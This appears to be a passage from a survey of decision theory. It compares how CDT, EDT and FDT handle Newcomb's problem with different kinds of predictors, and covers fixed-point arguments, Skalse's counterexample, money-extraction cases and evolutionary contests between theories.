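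In one of his invented examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor predicts the more common choice in each category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can be equally accurate about both, at 77%, if it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 14% of the larger one. The best accuracy in his other examples ranges from about 71% to 94%.

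Nobody has measured how accurate such a predictor would be. The nearest thing to evidence is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from their earlier answers about prisoner's dilemmas, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal expects that these figures are too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

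The overall accuracy is a bad guide for an agent who can work out the forecast for her own category, like the philosophy student described earlier. If she doesn't know her category, or knows nothing that sets it apart from the others, the overall figure applies to her. In an intermediate case, the overall accuracy is 0.7 and she knows that the two categories hold 80% and 20% of people, but has no idea how their members choose. She should then estimate the accuracy at about 0.72 if she is in the larger category and 0.63 if she is in the smaller. Either is high enough for EDT to recommend one box.

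### The case for two boxes against such a predictor

Neal argues for two-boxing here through a series of cases, starting from one where almost everybody agrees with CDT:

- **A lesion that affects desire.** This is the usual smoking lesion, where almost everyone thinks that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke.
- **A lesion that affects the decision rule.** Everyone has the same beliefs and the same desire to smoke, but people with the lesion tend to follow a rule that recommends smoking. They have no special craving to notice, so the tickle defence does not help EDT.
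- **An impersonal Newcomb problem.** The predictor makes a single forecast for everybody, based on what most people in the population choose. Participants know that the majority is 80%, but not which choice it favours. An agent who sees herself as typical thinks she is 80% likely to be in the majority, so EDT recommends one box.
- **Newcomb's problem with a predictor that uses categories.**

In each case, something the agent is uncertain about influences both her choice and the outcome she fears, but her choice has no effect on that outcome. He thinks she should therefore ignore the correlation between the two. The impersonal problem is the most persuasive step because the box is full for everyone or for no one, so in any population the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

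He suspects people resist this conclusion in the last case because the causal links are hard to picture. In his example, Norwegians and Italians have settled a town, and the predictor might be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores. He thinks the agent would clearly take both boxes if she knew exactly how these things were linked to her choice. Since that holds whatever the links are, she should take both even without knowing them.

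This last step does not hold under EDT. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies to a similar argument that learning the cause changes the problem, because the agent's act is evidence about the box only until she learns it. Neal answers with the lesion that affects the decision rule. He says EDT would have a person pay to find out whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the result. He finds this clearly irrational. With Newcomb's payoffs, however, EDT recommends against paying. Suppose that half of all boxes are full, the predictor is 80% accurate, and a $500 test would reveal the cause behind the forecast. Taking one box without the test is worth $800,000, while paying for the test and then taking both boxes is worth about $500,500. The earlier objection, that EDT recommends refusing such information even when it is free, is stronger.

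A theory that evaluates policies causally does no better than CDT against a predictor that reads the agent's traits, because changing her policy does not change those traits. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a prediction based on the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent who makes a plan at any time after birth will still plan to take both boxes.

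FDT's recommendation is less clear. The predictor has no model of the agent's reasoning, which suggests taking both boxes. But then followers of FDT would usually leave with $1,000, as followers of CDT do. FDT could instead recommend taking one box on the grounds that earlier participants, whose choices the predictor studied, were computing the same function. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

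### A predictor that reads or samples the policy

When an agent randomises, it matters whether the predictor can read her probabilities exactly or has to estimate them by running her policy several times. Suppose it runs her policy an odd number of times, with fresh randomness each time, and forecasts whatever the majority of runs do. If she takes one box with probability p, and the majority does so with probability q, she earns on average

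$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

With three runs, q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Neal works out the best policy for this case, and the same formula gives the others.

| How the predictor forecasts | Best probability of taking one box | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Majority of 3 runs | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| Majority of 101 runs | about 0.70 | about $1,000,287 |
| Exact reading, forecasting the likelier act | just above 0.5 | just under $1,000,500 |

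The more precisely the predictor reads the agent's policy, the more she gains by randomising. A precise predictor will detect even a slight preference for taking one box, so she can take both almost half the time without losing the million. This only works if the predictor must forecast a single act. Aaronson's predictor instead fills the box with the same probability that she takes one box. Her average payoff is then the same as with a predictor that runs her policy once, and she has no reason to randomise.

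Randomising can also make a predictor impossible. Neal shows this with Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance" problem, where the opaque box holds $100 or nothing and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor must be right more than 75% of the time.

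| Plan | Forecast "one box" | Forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

An agent who uses CDT to compare whole plans rejects both plans that bet on "right", because each is $50 worse than another plan under either forecast. The other two plans are equally good when she thinks each forecast is 50% likely. If she leans towards taking both boxes, she comes to expect the forecast "both", so taking one box looks better, but once she leans towards one box, taking both looks better. She keeps changing her mind until her time runs out, so her final choice is in effect random. If the predictor can't foresee where she will stop, it will be right only half the time. Neal concludes that no predictor using categories could be accurate enough about people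 who reason in this way. The same difficulty may arise in Death in Damascus, where the man wavers for much the same reason.

### A predictor that runs a copy

Neal argues that a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by simulating people's thoughts in detail. Someone's choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes back to her while she deliberates, or on whether her pencil breaks. The predictor cannot learn this from statistics about other people, because no one else has the same brain. It would have to measure her brain closely and then simulate her and the room she sits in.

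He doubts that this is feasible for humans. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and small errors could change the decision of someone who is wavering. A program on a digital computer is easy to copy exactly, but he regards a Newcomb problem for artificial agents as a different problem.

His argument applies to people who might make either choice. A stranger could confidently forecast, without simulating anything, the choice of a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for decades. But the story requires the predictor to be accurate about nearly everyone, including people who have never thought about the problem and will have hours to think about it after the forecast.

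If the predictor does run a detailed simulation, and if such a simulation would be conscious, then the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the copy. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and wants the real person to get as much money as possible. CDT then compares the effects of her choice in each case:

- If she is real, taking one box instead of two loses $1,000.
- If she is the copy, taking one box makes the predictor fill the real box, which gains $1,000,000.

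One-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends one box. It would do so even if she thought she had only a 0.1% chance of being the copy. EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. With a nearly perfect predictor, this margin is about twice CDT's, because EDT also counts the likelihood that the other version of her will do the same.

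This result depends on several conditions. A copy who cared only about her own fate would have no reason to help the real person, although Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who isn't sure which of the two she is. If simulations are not conscious, the agent knows that she is real, so she should take both boxes. If she could tell whether she was the simulation, she would take one box as the copy and both as the real person, and the prediction would be wrong. One can also object that this changes the original problem, because the agent is no longer sure that she is choosing after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal says that if she must be sure of this, a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

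He concludes that CDT gives the right answer with both kinds of predictor, and that FDT is unnecessary where it seemed most useful. But he admits that some predictors may fall between the two kinds, using simulations that are too accurate to count as statistics but not accurate enough to be conscious. FDT would still recommend taking one box in these cases, because it requires the predictor's model only to give the same output as the agent, not to be conscious.

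### Whether beliefs about copies always recover the best policy

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this approach extends. They consider problems in which parts of the world, such as predictors or twins, act with probabilities that depend on the agent's policy. They look for beliefs about where the agent might be under which CDT leads to the policy with the highest expected utility, as calculated beforehand.

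In one simple model of a predictor that is right 75% of the time, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails, it simulates the agent. The agent must then decide how likely she is to be the simulation. One rule, "halfing", gives heads and tails equal credence and splits the credence for tails equally between the simulation and the real agent, so her credence that she is the simulation is 1/4. Another, "thirding", gives each possible position a credence proportional to how often an agent is expected to be in it, which makes that credence 1/3. CDT recommends taking one box under either rule.

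Thirding has a useful general property, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997. If everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her, then the policy that is best beforehand is always ratifiable for a follower of CDT with these credences. Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors that are not copies, under conditions on how their behaviour varies with her policy:

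- **A polynomial that never reaches 0 or 1.** The predictor behaves as if it ran a fixed number of simulations and based its act on the results. The theorem about copies then applies directly.
- **Any continuous function.** Models with more and more simulations approximate the predictor as closely as one likes, and their best policies approach the best policies of the original problem.
- **Any differentiable function.** The simulations only have to reproduce the effect of small changes to the policy she expects to follow. The best policy is then exactly ratifiable.

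However, other policies may be ratifiable too. For differentiable functions, CDT with these beliefs permits every policy from which a small shift towards any act would bring no gain, to a first approximation. The predictor that takes the majority of three simulations shows how much this can allow. The agent has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, where her choice matters only if the other two disagree. Taking one box instead of two therefore changes her expected payoff by

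−1/4 × $1,000 + 3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000.

This is zero at p = 0.99983, the best policy, which CDT therefore permits. But it is also zero at p = 0.00017, where she earns $999.92, the lowest average of any policy. At p = 0 it is negative, so always taking both boxes, which earns $1,000, is ratifiable as well. An agent who expects all her copies to take both boxes has no reason to take only one herself.

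The approach fails for some predictors whose behaviour jumps as the policy changes. Cooper and colleagues report cases where no reasonable theory about which copy one is would always make the best policy acceptable to CDT. For example, if a predictor fills the box whenever p is at least one half, the best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns $1,000,500 on average. CDT permits a coin toss only if both acts look equally good. If the transparent box held $2,000 instead of $1,000, the coin toss would still be best, but acts that had looked equally good would no longer do so, provided the agent gives some credence to being real. To make them look equally good again, she would have to change that credence just because the prize had changed. The approach also needs the copies to randomise independently once their policies are fixed.

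### A predictor that responds to the act

So far the agent has chosen without knowing the forecast. When the boxes are transparent, she can see what the forecast was, and some forecasts become impossible. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that she will in fact take one box. The table shows whether each forecast would come true.

| If she sees it full | If she sees it empty | Forecast "one box", so it is full | Forecast "both", so it is empty |
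|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | True | False |
| Takes one | Takes both | True | True |
| Takes both | Takes one | False | False |
| Takes both | Takes both | False | True |

The third row describes the agent mentioned earlier who makes every forecast wrong, so no predictor can be accurate about her. The predictor's accuracy does not determine whether the agent in the second row gets $1,000,000 or $1,000.

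In a causal graph, this problem appears as a loop, because the act depends on the forecast she sees and the forecast depends on the act. MacDermott and colleagues stress that the contradiction does not depend on any view of causation. If an agent takes one box only when the million is absent, it is false even as a statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of the cases where she takes one box and empty in 99% of the cases where she takes both.

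Meacham's paper on binding avoids the contradiction by banning such policies. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the second box full. The forecast then depends on her decision rule instead of her act, so there is no loop. If she takes one box only when the million is absent, the predictor forecasts "both" and leaves the second box empty. She then takes one box and gets nothing. The forecast is still correct, because it was about what she would have done with a full box.

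The repair requires the modeller to specify which observation the forecast is about. That choice affects how much the agent can earn, as the two transparent versions of Newcomb's problem in the infra-Bayesian section showed. The infra-Bayesian model instead handles contradictions by letting their probability vanish.

### Accurate forecasts as fixed points

When an agent can respond to a forecast, an accurate forecast must be a fixed point, meaning that her response to it makes it true. The transparent-boxes problem shows that there may be one fixed point, several or none. Neal's search for an accuracy figure that stays correct after people hear it is also a search for a fixed point.

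Probabilistic forecasts can have a fixed point where definite forecasts have none. Suppose the predictor fills the transparent box with probability f, and call it accurate if f equals the overall probability that the agent takes one box. An agent who takes one box only when the million is absent takes one box with probability 1 − f, so the predictor is accurate when f = 1/2. This is a weaker kind of accuracy, because the agent still always does the opposite of what the box's contents indicate.

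The philosopher Amanda Askell describes an agent who defeats even probabilistic forecasts in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019). A machine predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Researchers then show a prediction to Bob, a rebel. If it gives an act a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't perform the act, and if it gives a lower probability, he does. Three assumptions cannot all hold:

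- Some process predicts every process accurately.
- Some process always does something other than what a prediction of its behaviour says.
- The second process can receive the first one's prediction.

The argument resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Askell thinks we may have to accept that some behaviour is unpredictable even with full information about an agent who uses no randomness. She does not find this very worrying, because prediction fails in cases where the prediction itself influences the predicted behaviour.

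Even if no one shows an agent the forecast, she can work it out herself if she has the predictor's program. She can run it on her own case and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A predictor that works by simulating her would then never finish, because the simulated agent would first run the predictor, which would first simulate her again.

Bob succeeds because his actual probability of acting jumps from 1 to 0 as the announced probability rises past 50%, so the two are never equal. If his probability varied continuously with the announcement, the two would have to be equal at some value, because a continuous curve from one side of a square to the opposite side must cross the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of acts. Bell and colleagues' guarantee that a ratifiable policy exists also depends on continuity.

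*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lets agents reason about one another by using reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. It must answer correctly if the probability is above or below q, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly q, and this randomising restores consistency.

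Suppose a program like Bob asks the oracle whether it is more than 50% likely to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so the answer would be wrong in both cases. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that a consistent set of answers exists for all such programs at once, though no computer program can produce them all. The oracle's answers are consistent with the program's output probabilities, but they don't predict its output on any one occasion.

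## Disputed point: whether a theory should be judged by what its policy earns

One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000,000 and two-boxers usually leave with $1,000. Both sides accept this, but one-boxers think it shows that two-boxing is a mistake. They taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?"

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Spohn once gave this reply too, but later found it self-pitying.

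Two-boxers have their own taunt, because every one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, phrase it as "why ain't you richer?" They cite Joyce's complaint that a one-boxer who answers this with the original taunt has changed the subject. In their view, missing out on the money makes a person look absurd but not irrational, and neither taunt gives the other side a reason to change its mind, because each side judges by a standard that the other rejects.

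### What each side compares

V(a, π) is the average payoff of act a to someone whose policy is π, where the forecast depends on π. Lewis compares two acts under the same policy, and V(both, π) is $1,000 more than V(one, π) whatever π is. The taunt compares two policies, each with the act it leads to. With a 99% predictor, V(one, one) is $990,000 and V(both, both) is $11,000. In the dialogue that opens *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica agrees that she would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, but taunts her opponent anyway. She thinks the comparison between policies is the one that matters.

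A model that leaves out the policy cannot represent Erica's comparison. If the states are "full" and "empty", Savage's model cannot represent that a full box is 99% likely for one kind of agent and 1% likely for another. Pearl's intervention on the act has the same limitation. Jeffrey's conditional probabilities do yield $990,000 and $11,000, but these are averages for two groups of people and may differ from what one person would earn under two different policies.

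In the smoking gene problem, people who quit are healthier on average than people who continue. But "if you're so smart, why aren't you healthy?" is a poor objection to a smoker, because the smoker's genes would be the same under either policy. The objection is similarly weak when the predictor bases its forecast only on the agent's schooling. It has force when a different policy would have led to a different forecast.

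A two-boxer can accept that one-boxing is rewarded but deny that the reward makes it rational. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes someone who gets a reward every time she honestly believes the conclusion of a fallacious argument. She benefits from this disposition, but the argument is still fallacious. A one-boxer may answer that beliefs should follow the evidence, whereas the only aim in Newcomb's problem is money. The two-boxer also aims for money but thinks that taking both boxes serves that aim better.

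### Why Lewis called it a standoff

Lewis hoped to show that a good enough predictor could reward irrational choices on any account of rationality, so that one-boxers would have to accept his reply. But he concluded that they can consistently reject it.

Suppose the predictor announces that it will now leave the million only for people it expects to make the choice that is irrational under EDT. As before, let x be the agent's probability that the box is full given one-boxing, and let y be that probability given two-boxing. One-boxing is rational under EDT when x − y is above 0.001.

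- If x − y is below 0.001, one-boxing is the irrational choice, so the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. But then x − y is close to 1.
- If x − y is above 0.001, two-boxing is the irrational choice, so the predictor fills the box for two-boxers. But then x − y is close to −1.
- If x − y is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational and the box is always empty. But then x − y is about 0.

Each assumption contradicts itself, so the predictor cannot carry out its plan if the agent knows the plan. Under EDT, a choice is rational if the agent expects a large enough reward for making it.

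This protects followers of EDT only at the moment of choice. Before they play Transparent Newcomb, they know that they will take both boxes and average $11,000, while followers of FDT average about $990,000. Followers of FDT can therefore taunt them for earning less, just as followers of EDT taunt two-boxers. A follower of EDT would have to answer much as Lewis did, that the million was usually not there to take when she chose.

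### Fair problems

Anyone can design a problem in which a given theory loses, for example by paying $1,000,000 only to followers of a rival theory. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such a problem is no evidence against the theory. They want to judge theories by "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor considers only whether she will take one box, not why. A problem in which a mind reader paid people for what they would do in some other problem would be unfair. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. Kosoy proposes a narrower standard that counts only pseudocausal problems as fair, which excludes the perfect predictor who goes by what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

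In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) describes a problem that fits Yudkowsky and Soares's definition but can defeat any theory. The agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $2,000 if theory X forbids taking it and nothing if X permits it. The agent knows this rule.

| What X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | A rival can get |
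|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

The organiser works out what X permits and sets out the same boxes for everyone, without having to forecast what the agent will do. A follower of X therefore can't say, as Lewis did, that her rivals had more money in front of them. The payoff depends only on the act she performs, which is an even stricter condition than Yudkowsky and Soares require.

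In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of their FDT agent, Fiona, would. They consider this unfair to Fiona and would rather compare her result with that of Carl, a CDT agent, in a game built around Carl. They don't know a general way to convert problems like this.

Skalse's problem is easy to convert because only X has to change. In the version built around FDT, Fiona reasons that if FDT's output were "opaque", the opaque box would be empty, so she takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. In the version built around CDT and Carl's initial credences, Carl takes the opaque box and gets nothing if he thinks it is more than 50% likely to be full. Otherwise he gets $1,000. Fiona does at least as well as Carl, but they no longer face the same boxes.

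Skalse also asks when two agents face the same problem. The test could be whether their environments work in the same way, whether they make the same observations, or whether they have the same credences. If a follower of X and her rival each know which theory they follow, they will have different credences about the opaque box given each act, so requiring the same credences would protect FDT from the counterexample. But it would also exclude many comparisons in Newcomb's problem, and so protect CDT from the taunt, because followers of EDT and CDT who know their own theories can predict their own choices and therefore expect different contents in the opaque box.

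*Defending Functional Decision Theory* uses a similar rule to answer the Procreation case, in which an agent must decide whether to have children, knowing that they would make the agent's life worse. The agent's father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so an FDT agent has children in order to exist, while a CDT agent does not and is happier. The post argues that the two agents face different probabilities and that the FDT agent takes the best option available. Two-boxers defend their choice in Newcomb's problem in much the same way.

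### Paying for a box that is probably empty

Lewis's reply works best when the agent had no way to avoid the poor result. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where the agent could walk away. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer knows that her predictions are 75% accurate.

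The box he buys holds $3 only if she was wrong, so his expected return on the dollar he pays is 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. He loses 25 cents on average, so under EDT he should buy nothing.

Under CDT, the buyer values each box using the probabilities he assigns to its contents before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to be full. The expected value of that box is at least $1.50, so CDT recommends buying it. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

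The loss can even be certain. Suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A CDT buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

*Frustration and Delay* describes a similar loss. A brain scan has predicted which of two boxes the agent will end up taking, and $1,000,000 has been put in the other. She can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. CDT values at least one of the boxes at $500,000 or more if she takes it now. But it treats her later choice as an event that the scan has probably predicted, so it values waiting at little more than $1,000. An agent who follows CDT therefore declines the $1,000 and probably gets an empty box anyway.

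### How a causal theorist can reply

The seller needs only a slight edge in predicting the buyer, which matters because a causal theorist might object that nobody could predict him well enough. If she can tell which box he will buy 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the other. CDT values one of the boxes at $1.01 or more, but the buyer gets 0.49 × $2.02, or about 99 cents, on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

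The buyer would benefit from choosing a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict. If the seller has filled one box, the buyer earns 50 cents on average this way. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, and a seller who sees him toss it could empty both boxes. The threat of empty boxes would make a CDT buyer choose without the coin, and he would lose money again.

He could also defend the Monday payment by pointing out that other theories change their advice over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one box before the forecast but taking both boxes afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the agent there loses her influence over the box when the predictor examines her, whereas she loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday.

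The remaining replies change CDT:

- **Require a ratifiable choice.** None of the three options is ratifiable. If the buyer expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy neither, both are probably full.
- **Choose a whole policy on Monday.** He then refuses to pay the 20 cents, since buying nothing on either day costs less. But this does not stop him buying a box when there is only the one decision.
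- **Use several probability distributions and judge each act by its worst case.** Each box is probably empty according to one of the distributions, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, prefers a version of CDT that uses the agent's credences at the moment of choice. On this version, no option in the seller's problem is stable, so the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than a follower of EDT. If the seller can foresee it, no state of mind is stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, but he can understand the view that rationality gives no advice in this case. His version of CDT therefore no longer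 recommends buying. But Oesterheld and Conitzer specified a seller who can foresee the purchase, and for that case Schwarz relies on intuition rather than a rule of the theory.

Schwarz also discusses a problem by Gallow in which CDT does make a firm recommendation, but following it loses money. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the next and −$100 in the one after that. Whether it predicted that she would keep her box or swap it, the next box holds $100 more than hers. A follower of CDT therefore swaps and ends up with −$60, while a follower of EDT keeps her box and breaks even.

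Schwarz replies that the set-up favours followers of EDT, because the predictor has put $0 in their first box and −$100 in the first box of CDT followers. The problem is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because the predictor responds to whether an agent will swap, not to which theory she follows. The two sides describe the same predictor differently, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

### Scoring a theory by imposing it on everyone

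Sjölander complains that both sides claim superior performance without defining it. His framework, already mentioned for its result on EDT and CDT, uses structural equations. Each one sets a variable as a function of its causes and a random term, which covers everything the model leaves out. An agent is one complete set of values for the random terms, and a population is a probability distribution over such sets. For Newcomb's problem the variables are:

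- **G**, the traits that the predictor uses, such as age and education
- **D**, the agent's decision theory, which depends on G
- **M**, her own model of the world, which depends on G and D
- **Y**, the forecast, which depends on G and D and is 1 for "both" and 0 for "one box"
- **A**, her act, which depends on G, D and M and is 1 for both boxes and 0 for one
- **U**, her payoff, which is $1,000 × A + $1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

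The agent applies her theory to M, which represents her beliefs, and not to the real probabilities. The score of a theory d is E(U(d)), the average payoff if a policy-maker set everyone's theory D to d.

Sjölander adds a third theory, personal decision theory (PDT). EDT and CDT, as he defines them, use averages over the population, whereas a PDT agent maximises the payoff she expects for herself. Suppose that 60% of people get 1 from smoking and 0 from abstaining, and the other 40% get the reverse. If everyone had a correct model and followed CDT, they would all smoke and average 0.6. If they all followed PDT instead, each would choose the act that is better for them and get 1.

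Sjölander proves that PDT scores at least as well as any other theory under the same two assumptions as his result for CDT and EDT. The agents' models must be correct about whatever their theory tells them to maximise, and the theory must affect payoffs only through the act. The first assumption is much more demanding for PDT than for CDT, because a CDT agent needs to know only the average effect of smoking, while a PDT agent needs to know exactly what smoking would do to her. Much of PDT's advantage therefore comes from better information. A CDT agent who knew as much about herself would make the same choice. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understand CDT in this personal way.

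In Newcomb's problem, where the second assumption can fail, PDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same act to everyone lead to the same forecasts, so PDT scores the same as CDT. Both score lower than EDT if the choice of theory changes the chance of a "both" forecast by more than 0.001.

For theories that randomise, let p be the probability of taking both boxes and q(p) the resulting probability that the predictor forecasts "both". The score is $1,000 × p + $1,000,000 × (1 − q(p)). If the slope of q is always below 0.001, always taking both boxes is best, and if it is always above 0.001, always taking one is best. Between these extremes, Sjölander says the best p is where the slope equals 0.001, but the slope can also equal 0.001 at the worst p, as it does for the predictor that goes by the majority of three simulations.

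Scoring a theory by what its policy earns addresses the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" by comparing policies and letting the forecast change with each one. Lewis could accept all the scores and still take both boxes, because they evaluate a policy chosen before the forecast, whereas the agent chooses after it. Learners that settle on two boxes, such as those of Bell and colleagues, would also score badly.

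Imposing a theory on everyone can also favour it for reasons unrelated to prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma between strangers, a rule of always cooperating would score well if everyone followed it, because every opponent would cooperate too. Someone who adopted the rule alone would not get this benefit. In Sjölander's model, agents act independently, and he leaves interactions between them to future work.

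### Letting theories compete

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulates an evolutionary contest in which FDT competes directly with other theories within one population. Topper argues that FDT also performs well in more classical problems of game theory. Topper favours whichever theory most effectively maximises expected utility, and sets aside which one makes the most metaphysical sense.

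The winner of any such contest depends on which problems the agents face. Suppose a population is half FDT agents and half CDT agents, and each group's share of the next generation is proportional to its total earnings. After one round of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, FDT agents make up 99.9% of the population. After one round of Skalse's problem with FDT as the theory X, they make up only a third, because each FDT agent earns $1,000 and each CDT agent, who can work out that the opaque box is full, earns $2,000. In a mixture of the two problems, FDT agents earn more on average if more than one problem in a thousand is Newcomb's. This threshold is low because the million is so much larger than the other prizes. If it were $3,000, more than a third of the problems would have to be Newcomb's for FDT agents to earn more.
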